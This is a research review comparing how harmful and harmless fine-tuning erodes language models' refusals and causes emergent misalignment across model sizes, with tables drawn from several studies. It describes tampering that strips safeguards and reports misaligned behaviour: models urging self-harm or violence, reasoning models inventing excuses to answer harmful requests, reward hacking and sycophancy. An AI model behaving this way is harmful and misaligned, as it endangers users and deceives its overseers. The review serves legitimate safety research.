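#### What a worst-case search can't show

These results don't show how quickly each model lost its refusals. Suppose that harmfulness after t training steps is

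0.85 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is 25 steps for a large model and 100 for a small one. After 50 steps, the large model scores 0.73 and the small one 0.33. After 1,000 steps, both score 0.85. A search that can choose long runs will report 0.85 for each, although the large model changed four times as fast. The similar worst cases are therefore compatible with the finding that larger models learn harmful data faster.

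A test with a small, fixed amount of training would reveal the difference in speed, but its result could depend heavily on when training stops. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the harmless instruction set, and tracked both its safety score and how far its weights moved in the direction that training on unsafe answers would take them. At first the weights moved quickly in that direction, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. Before such a collapse, two models could look equally safe even if one was much closer to it.

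Repeated measurements avoid this problem. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one which fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They tested 11 models at regular intervals during harmful fine-tuning and summarised each run with

TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt

where S is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on general tests. A higher value is meant to indicate more resistance.

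Resistance did not rise steadily with size. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 0.277, 0.334 and 0.284. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion scored 0.194, 0.320 and 0.316. However, this measure concerns dangerous knowledge, and a model can lose its refusals without learning any biology. A larger model also usually knows more biology, which lowers S, and more about everything else, which raises C. These effects could cancel out in the score, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence about durability.

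### Base and post-trained versions

*TamperBench* also offers a crude test of prior alignment, because it includes both the base and post-trained versions of most models. If post-training makes refusals durable, the post-trained version should end up less harmful after the same kinds of tampering. That happened in Qwen3, but in Llama 3 the post-trained versions ended up more harmful. The table shows average scores after malicious tampering, from a small grading model trained to imitate the full grader:

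| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

The full grader gave higher scores but showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-4B, it gave the post-trained version 0.76 and the base version 0.84.

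Answer quality again explains part of these differences. The post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests and its base version 9%, and this difference accounts for roughly three fifths of the gap between them. The rest comes from less specific and less convincing answers. Hossain and colleagues think Llama 3's post-training teaches the models to follow instructions well, and that this skill survives the tampering. A tampered chat model then gives more useful answers to harmful requests than a tampered base model.

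The refusal rates are more informative about durability than the overall scores. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-8B refused 11% of requests on average, and its base version refused 10%. Both versions of Llama-3-8B refused 10%. At this size, post-training made almost no difference to how often a model refused after someone had deliberately trained it to comply.

The 1-billion-parameter Llama models seem to be an exception, because the base version refused 20% of requests and the post-trained version refused 12%. But the grader may have counted some failures to answer as refusals. Hossain and colleagues read ten of the base model's answers after one kind of tampering and found no refusals. In two of the ten, the model just continued the user's text without replying.

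Some base models already have some alignment. Before any tampering, the base version of Qwen3-4B refused four of the ten harmful requests that the researchers checked by hand, while the Llama base models refused none. Qwen3's pretraining text may have included conversations with an assistant. If so, the Qwen3 comparison is between a less aligned model and a more aligned one, while the Llama comparison is closer to one between an unaligned model and an aligned one.

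Among the five models with added protections, only one clearly refused more often than the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It was trained with TAR, a method that simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training, and it still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering. However, it had lost much of its ability even before the tampering, scoring only 18% on MMLU-Pro while the other protected models scored at least 40%.

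### Harmless data

Most companies that fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its refusals, so they need to know how ordinary data affects them. *TamperBench* gives only a partial answer. In an earlier version of the study, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 0.34 after fine-tuning on harmless text, and the versions of Llama-3-8B scored between 0.41 and 0.62. With revised tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35. The apparent advantage of Qwen3-8B's lower score may therefore depend on the details of the test.

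These figures also come from a search for the most damaging settings, so they probably overstate the damage a typical developer would see. A high score after tampering doesn't always mean the model lost many refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.65 beforehand, so it had few to lose.

#### The same data at three sizes

Wang and colleagues provide a closer test of size. They ranked examples from Dolly by how strongly each one pushed Qwen3-8B toward unsafe behaviour, and formed five groups of 1,000 examples from across the ranking. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes, using a separate copy for each group. These are the harmful compliance rates afterwards:

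| Dolly examples | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest group | 71.3% | 55.1% | 28.9% |
| Second group | 29.5% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Third group | 10.2% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Fourth group | 7.3% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Safest group | 2.6% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Average | 24.1% | 20.8% | 10.3% |

This is the clearest sign so far that a larger released model can keep its refusals better when the new data is harmless. The ranking could bias the comparison, because the examples that do most damage to the 8-billion-parameter model may not be the worst ones for another model. If so, the supposedly safer groups should do more damage to the larger models. This happened with the 14-billion-parameter model, whose average was only slightly lower than the smallest model's. But the 32-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate in all five groups, which a poor ranking can't easily explain.

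The training settings are a more serious concern. All three models had the same LoRA rank and learning rate, and the paper doesn't report how well each learned the Dolly answers. If the same settings changed the largest model less, it would have kept more refusals because it learned less. When Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance after training on the riskiest group was only 13.9%, a larger improvement than the one from quadrupling the model's size.

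The comparison also omits each model's rate before fine-tuning, so it shows the level that remained but not how much was lost. It does not include repeated runs either, and in experiments by Cao and colleagues, changing only the random seed moved harmful compliance by as much as 26 points. Only the 42-point difference in the riskiest group is larger than that.

Models of similar size from different families differed in harmful compliance about as much as the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on two Llama models, with a separate ranking for each. Averaged over the five groups, harmful compliance was 36.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 13.7% for the older Llama-2-7b-Chat. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how well a model will keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Choosing a larger Qwen3 model may lower the risk, but fine-tuning on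 1,000 harmless examples still raised the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance to as much as 29%.

#### Harmless answers to requests that a model would refuse

Some harmless examples do more damage partly because they train the model to answer requests it tends to refuse. Chat models sometimes refuse innocent requests because the wording resembles that of a harmful request. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested the effect of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such requests. The researchers reworded 100 ordinary instructions in four ways, each more likely than the last to trigger a refusal, and kept the original harmless answers.

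Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in four sets, respectively, and its average harm score was 1.01. After separate LoRA training on each set, the score was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. After training on the original instructions, it was 1.00.

This could help explain the result for Qwen3. If a larger model is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, it will refuse fewer requests in an ordinary dataset, so fewer of the training examples will show it answering a request it would have refused. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but researchers could check it by counting how many Dolly requests each model refuses before training. Developers of any model can do the same with their own data and examine the requests the model refuses.

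#### Training in reasoning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also severely weaken refusals in large models. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied released models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained to reason step by step about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the chat models fulfilled fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Afterward, they fulfilled between 60% and 95%. The grader counted even mildly harmful answers, but the increase is too large for that to explain it.

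In many cases the models found reasons to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. One model, asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, recognised the problem but then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Such reasoning preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

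The released models had different training data and methods, so the range from 60% to 95% can't show whether larger ones did better or worse. Given that range, though, the advantage of Qwen3-32B on Dolly may not carry over to other harmless training. Yong and Bach also cite a study in which models became much safer when researchers prevented them from reasoning before they answered. A developer who tests a model with its reasoning switched off could therefore miss most of the damage.

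Yong and Bach repeated the training with safety data for only one model, and found the damage fairly easy to prevent. The original run used 1,000 reasoning problems to train a Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters. When they added 50 examples of reasoning about safety, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well on the reasoning tests as before.

Two further-trained versions of the same model can also differ widely. *aiXamine* (2026) compared released versions of Qwen2.5-14B that different developers had trained to imitate stronger reasoning. One was better than the original model at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers, while the version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 was far worse. Both have 14 billion parameters, so the difference must come from the later training.

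## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, compared across model sizes

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. It may vary with model size differently from the loss of refusals. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the largest models have shown the most emergent misalignment. With other training data, models of a few billion parameters show it too, and the trend with size is less regular.

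Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the end of humanity.

The original study offered only thin evidence that larger models were more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the study relied on eight questions per model, which Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. Those questions gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Since the choice of questions can more than triple the rate, eight questions are a weak basis for comparing models of different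 sizes.

### Thirteen models and two kinds of code

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples, a single pass and the same LoRA rank throughout. They ran the open models with two random seeds.

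The test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 for each of eight themes such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. It uses sentences instead of questions because a base model can continue a sentence without having learned to answer questions. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. One sentence asks what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but hunted the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

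The difference score for a model is

Δ = average rating after secure code − average rating after insecure code

so a positive score means that the insecure code did more harm. Suppose that a model averages 9 before any fine-tuning, 8.5 after secure code and 7 after insecure code. Its Δ is 1.5, although its rating fell by 2, because half a point of the fall would have happened with any code. This isolates the effect of the bad content, but it isn't a measure of durability. A model that lost all its good traits after both kinds of code would score 0.

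| Open model | Parameters | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | One seed |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | One seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 | Neither |
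| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | No data | Not on the first |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 | Neither |

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, shifted significantly on both seeds. GPT-4o also shifted, with a Δ of 2.38, though other scores in the paper (90.4% after secure code and 77.0% after insecure code) imply a gap of only about 1.3 points out of 10. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

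Across all 13 models, size and Δ had a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012), but this correlation depends heavily on the few largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment occurs consistently only above a threshold of about 200 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code barely changed its refusals. It still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 99.0% after fine-tuning on secure code. But its accuracy was 63.5% instead of 83.0% on TruthfulQA, and 26.9% instead of 50.0% on a deception test. Testing only refusals would have missed nearly all of the damage, so if emergent misalignment changes with model size, refusals may not follow the same trend.

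#### How sharp is the threshold?

The threshold looks less sharp in the scores than in the count of significant results. Llama-3.1-70B has an average Δ of 1.53, higher than Qwen3-235B's 1.12. It wasn't counted as a consistent case only because its first run had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also scored higher than Qwen3-235B on both seeds, but its first run wasn't significant.

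The ordering by size also depends on how parameters are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of them, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both use fewer than 70 billion per token, so by that count they would be smaller than Llama-3.1-70B.

Models of the same size also differed widely. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average Δ of 3.74, about twice that of its base version. But the base version of Qwen3-30B shifted more than the chat version (0.67 against 0.27). All three models that shifted on only one seed were base models, so the effect can't be only a loss of what post-training added. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that a model's initial alignment was related to how far its alignment fell, separately from its size.

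#### Reckless medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time all 12 became significantly more misaligned on the 240 sentences, including the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters. Larger models still shifted more, and the correlation between size and shift rose to 0.90.

Some of that shift may be the trained behaviour. The sentences include themes such as harm to people and human safety, which reckless medical advice involves directly and insecure code does not. A model trained to give such advice could score badly on those themes without having changed more broadly.

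TruthfulQA is less related to the medical training, so it better shows how far the damage spread. Seven of the 12 models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, became less truthful, and the correlation with size was 0.72. Fine-tuning on insecure code also made the base version, Llama-3.1-8B, less truthful on both seeds. So even in this study, the finding that models below 200 billion parameters don't shift consistently holds only for one kind of training data and one test.

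### The broad shift often comes after the task is learned

During the training on code, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model at regular intervals over about 40 steps. They tested how securely each copy wrote code and measured progress on the task as

progress = (C₀ − C) / (C₀ − C₁)

where C is the copy's code security score, C₀ is the score at the start and C₁ is the score at the end. If the score falls from 80 to 30 over the whole run, a copy that scores 35 has made 90% of the progress.

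For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the last copy with no significant difference between training on insecure and secure code. They call this copy safe.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Progress on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75% |
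| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 99% |

On average, the models had made 93% of their progress on the task before the broad shift appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided a significant shift while keeping at least 90% of task performance. The paper's title calls the models overtrained because the harm came mostly from fine-tuning that continued after the model had learned the task.

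"Safe" overstates the result here, because a difference that isn't significant can still be real, and the last copy that passes may have passed by luck. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the early-stopped copies with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the prompt called for malice, evil or insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. Much of Qwen3-235B's bad disposition had apparently developed by the stopping point.

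DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. With the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped copy's completions were misaligned, compared with 36% after training on secure code and 74% after full training.

Early stopping did not work for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of only 39% of the progress, this time measured by training loss, and no model could keep 90% of its progress without becoming misaligned. The loss of truthfulness came later, and in four of the six cases with a safe copy, stopping early avoided it and kept more than 90% of the progress.

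#### Comparing models after equal steps

These timings make it risky to compare models after the same number of steps. If Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped every run at step 10, only DeepSeek-V3.1 would have shifted. By step 20, one of the two Qwen3-235B runs had also shifted. Llama-3.1-70B shifted only after step 28. The models that had not shifted by the end may be immune or may need more training, and we can't tell which from a 40-step run.

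Size alone doesn't explain the timing either. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same number of parameters, but one shifted soon after step 8 and the other after step 36.

Learning rates also complicate the comparison, because Schreiber and Goldstein set them separately for each model using standard rules of thumb. A rate slightly too high for the largest models would make their broad shift appear sooner and create a trend with size. The learning rate can have an effect that large. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein retrained it at 3% of the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, but its Δ fell from 2.38 to 0.56.

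A fairer comparison would stop training each model once it writes insecure code at the same rate as the others. The progress measure doesn't do this, because it compares each model with its own final score. A small model that barely learned to write insecure code would still reach 100% at the end of its run.

### Smaller models and other training data

Several other studies included models well below 200 billion parameters, and their results conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a 2025 study by Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were less misaligned (correlation −0.63, p = 0.07, which implies about nine models). They calculate that the study had only a 49% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. They consider the finding compatible with their own result because misalignment was rare at every size Dickson tested. That is reasonable, but it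 means the evidence that misalignment increases with size comes mainly from models above 32 billion parameters.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, and produced broad misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with any general minimum model size for the effect, let alone one of 200 billion parameters.

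The rates in small models were sometimes low, though. *Position* (2026), a critique of methods in this field, cites rates below 10% from Turner and colleagues for Llama and Gemma models trained on the sports data. In its own experiments, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on harmless aesthetic preferences. The rate was 4.5% after training on crude jokes and similar preferences. Such figures need a control, because a rate of a few per cent might come from fine-tuning on unusual data, whether or not the data are bad.

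#### Comparisons within one family

Comparing two sizes from the same family removes some of the differences between developers. Schreiber and Goldstein report two such comparisons from 2025, both with Qwen3. Chua and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and found misalignment rates of about 42% in the 32-billion-parameter model and 0% to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's rate was 0% after training on insecure code.

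Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in how their answers were graded, a behavior called reward hacking. The resulting broad misalignment was weak or absent in both Qwen3 models but stronger in larger models.

Both studies support a trend with size. Schreiber and Goldstein also consider the result of Chua and colleagues consistent with a size threshold, but any threshold in that data would lie between 8 and 32 billion parameters, not at 200 billion.

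Even the lower threshold is doubtful. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using Turner and colleagues' three kinds of bad advice. The researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal share of ordinary conversations, hoping to limit other effects of narrow training. Five runs produced almost no broad misalignment. In the sixth, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points). An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore become broadly misaligned even when half its training data is harmless, and whether it does can depend on the subject of the bad advice.

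#### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues made a broader comparison, fine-tuning eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and bad advice on law, finance and cars. They used 3,202 prompts to test for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity. They left out prompts on the subject each model was trained on, so a model trained on bad medical advice wasn't marked down for giving it.

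If r₀ is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate afterwards, the score is

(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the behaviour has covered half the distance to 100%. These are the averages over all the behaviours and datasets:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
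| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The scores had no clear relation to model size. The rank correlation between size and score was −0.12. Gemma 3 scored about the same at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 scored slightly lower at 32 billion than at 8 billion. Seven of the eight models scored clearly above zero, so broad shifts are common below 200 billion parameters. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts averaged −0.02, so it is unlikely that the test prompts or ordinary fine-tuning caused the shifts.

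The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, may be less resistant than it looks. The LoRA training didn't modify the mechanism that most of its layers use to process text, so the training may have had less influence on the model. At the other extreme, Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 percentage points on ability tests, which could explain part of its high score.

The Qwen3 result is in the opposite direction to Chua and colleagues' result for the same two sizes. Domingues and colleagues averaged over many kinds of data and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, while Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of coherent answers by 27 percentage points in the smaller Qwen3 and 13 in the larger one, and the score excludes incoherent answers.

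The study has only one seed per combination and no model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a steep rise beyond that size. It also partly supports Schreiber and Goldstein on insecure code. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average misalignment rate after training on insecure code was 0.00 across these models. But the same copies scored 0.18 for discrimination, so the apparent absence of an effect depends on which questions are used.

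Differences in answer length within the training data can also distort results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but traced most of this apparent recovery to a difference in answer length. With the lengths matched, the models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. If answer length has that much influence, a comparison between model sizes needs identical training data. The studies by Dickson, Turner, Chua, Taylor and their colleagues did not all use the same data.

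This evidence contradicts a general threshold at 200 billion parameters, although in one study, with insecure code and one set of test sentences, only models above that size shifted on both seeds. A gradual increase with size is still plausible, particularly for medical advice, where Schreiber and Goldstein's trend and Chua and colleagues' comparison are consistent.

### Predicting the spread from what the model learned

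These studies mostly compare how misaligned models become outside the training subject, without checking that the models learned the bad behaviour equally well within it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured both. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on either medicine or extreme sports, and counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs. Varying the learning rate and other settings produced copies of each model that had learned the behaviour to very different degrees.

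The two rates were closely related. If p_in is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and p_out the share on another subject, then

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Like log-odds, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope β and the intercept α depend on the pair of subjects.

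For example, when models were trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on which model graded the answers and how. With a slope of 0.6 and an assumed intercept of −0.5, consider a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time. That rate converts to 1, so the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1. Converting back gives a prediction of 54% unsafe answers about home repairs.

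All five models lay close to the same line for this pair of subjects. The line explained 97% of the variation, even though the models came from four families and one model, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture. To test whether the line could predict new models, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, so with a prediction of 54%, the true figure would usually fall between about 44% and 64%.

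#### How size could matter without changing the line

A larger model could move further along the line while the line stays the same. In the same example, suppose that after the same training, a small model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time and a large one 84%. The line predicts unsafe advice about home repairs in 31% and 54% of cases. The large model's rate is higher because it learned more of the medical behaviour, and the line predicts the same rate for any model that had learned as much. An experiment that measured only home repairs would wrongly suggest that misalignment spreads further in larger models.

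This would connect emergent misalignment to plasticity. If larger models take up bad behaviour from fewer examples, as Bowen and colleagues found in most families, they would also show more of it elsewhere after the same training. This alone could explain the correlation of 0.90 for medical advice. A steeper or higher line in larger models could also explain it, and would be a worse problem because a developer couldn't avoid it by training the larger model for less time.

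The late appearance of misalignment after training on code might fit such a line too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that shorter training and lower learning rates reduced the spread mainly by reducing what the model learned, which seems to contradict the success of early stopping. But insecure code is much further from questions about power or violence than medicine is from home repairs, so its line could be much lower. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −3.5, both invented for illustration, a model that writes insecure code 93% of the time would give misaligned answers about 2% of the time. A model that writes it 99.9% of the time would give them 34% of the time. Nearly all of the broad harm would come from the last few points of learning, so the misalignment would seem to emerge suddenly after the model had learned the task.

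#### What can change the line

The slope of the line varies. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. OLMo is about the same size as three of them, so something else about the model or its training must explain its lower slope.

How broadly fine-tuning changes a model also depends on the kind of behaviour it is trained on. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained the models to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions, and the models became about equally sycophantic on finance, security and sport.

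Restricting which layers training could modify changed the slope the most. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs that had learned the unsafe behaviour equally well, to at least 50%, training the last layers gave a median of 28 percentage points fewer unsafe answers on other subjects. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, moved the slope by at most 0.13 in the model they tested.

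#### Why five models can't settle the question

The study's models range from 7 to 14 billion parameters, a single doubling, while the largest of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models is about 170 times the size of the smallest. The two Qwen2.5 models are the study's only pair from the same family that differs in size. With typical errors of 10 points, a modest effect of size could easily go unnoticed over one doubling but become large over seven.

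To test whether model size itself affects how far misalignment spreads, researchers could train models from one family, ranging from a few billion to several hundred billion parameters, until each gives bad medical advice equally often. If the largest then gives more unsafe advice on other subjects, size does have an effect. If they all give about the same amount, misalignment spread further in the larger models in earlier studies only because they had learned more from the same training.

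## Does more safety training make refusals last longer?

Model size doesn't reliably predict how well refusals last, so the amount of safety training a model has had might be a better predictor. The simplest test is to give copies of one model different amounts of safety data, then fine-tune them all identically. More safety data usually preserves more refusals, but the benefit is uneven, and a model with a perfect safety score can lose most of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

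### Changing the amount of safety data

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, used direct preference optimisation to train copies of the base model Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. They then fine-tuned each copy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to the paper's main text, the copy trained on the least safety data then fulfilled 33% of harmful requests, and the copy trained on the most fulfilled 15%.

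The paper gives other figures for the same experiment elsewhere. These are from its appendix:

| Safety examples | Harmful compliance before maths | Harmful compliance after maths | Safety directions retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% | 39% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% | 45% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% | 46% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% | 56% |

A third set of results gives rates of 47% with the least safety data and 11% with the most. More safety data helped in every version, but the benefit could be from 18 to 38 percentage points. Each rate also comes from only 100 requests, so the two middle rows are too close to rank.

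The copies differed in training length and helpfulness as well as in the amount of safety data. Each made three passes over its data, so the one with the most trained for about three times as many steps as the one with the least. HH-RLHF also includes training data for helpfulness, and average helpfulness was 2.08 out of 5 for the copy with the most data and 1.36 for the copy with the least.

#### Safety directions in the weights

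For the last column of the table, Perin and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find what alignment had changed. They then split the change in each weight matrix into simple components, ordered by strength. The strongest three to six components alone were enough to keep the model's harmful compliance rate at 0%.

They call the directions of the strongest components the safety subspace, and measure its importance by

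R = size of the change within the safety subspace / size of the whole change

The table shows R after the maths training divided by R before it, both calculated from the ten strongest components. The copies that retained more of their original R generally kept more refusals.

R falls whenever fine-tuning moves the weights in unrelated directions, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning reversed the safety changes. Suppose alignment moved the weights a distance of 1, and fine-tuning then moved them a distance of 2 at right angles to both that change and the safety subspace. The total distance is √5, so R falls to 1/√5, or 45%, of its earlier value. If alignment had moved the weights 1.5 instead, R would fall less, to 60%. The trend in the table could therefore just mean that longer alignment training moved the weights further.

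The researchers also strengthened the safety directions without any new data, which is a better test of whether those directions matter. In the copy with 65,600 examples, they added 1.25 times the part of the change that lay in the six strongest directions. This cut harmful compliance from 52% to 7% after training on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. However, helpfulness before fine-tuning fell from 2.08 to 1.79, and the model answered some harmful requests with just "No" or "None".

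#### Cases where more data didn't help

Perin and colleagues also compared the smallest and largest amounts of safety data on other fine-tuning sets and on Mistral-7B. All four aligned models started at 0%. These are the harmful compliance rates after fine-tuning:

| Model | Later data | 22,500 safety examples | 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
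| Llama-2-7B | "Absolutely Obedient Agent" | 69% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | "Absolutely Obedient Agent" | 48% | 37% |

More safety data helped in four of the six comparisons. The two exceptions are not strong evidence against a benefit, because a difference of 10 points on 100 requests could be chance. The results for the ten obedient conversations also varied between runs. The Mistral model with more safety data fulfilled 68%, 0% and 42% of harmful requests in three runs.

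### A perfect starting score

A safety test can't distinguish between models that refuse almost all harmful requests. Suppose one model refuses 99.9% of them and another refuses 99.9999%. On a test of 330 requests, both will usually score 100%. If fine-tuning then cuts the odds of refusal a thousandfold, the first will refuse about half the requests and the second will still refuse 99.9%.

Guo and colleagues compared models with the same perfect score. They started with two released chat models, whose developers had already trained them to refuse, and added either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. Both amounts brought harmful compliance down to 0%, from 6.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers then fully fine-tuned each copy on 100 harmless examples:

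| Model | Later data | No extra safety data | 256 examples | About 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
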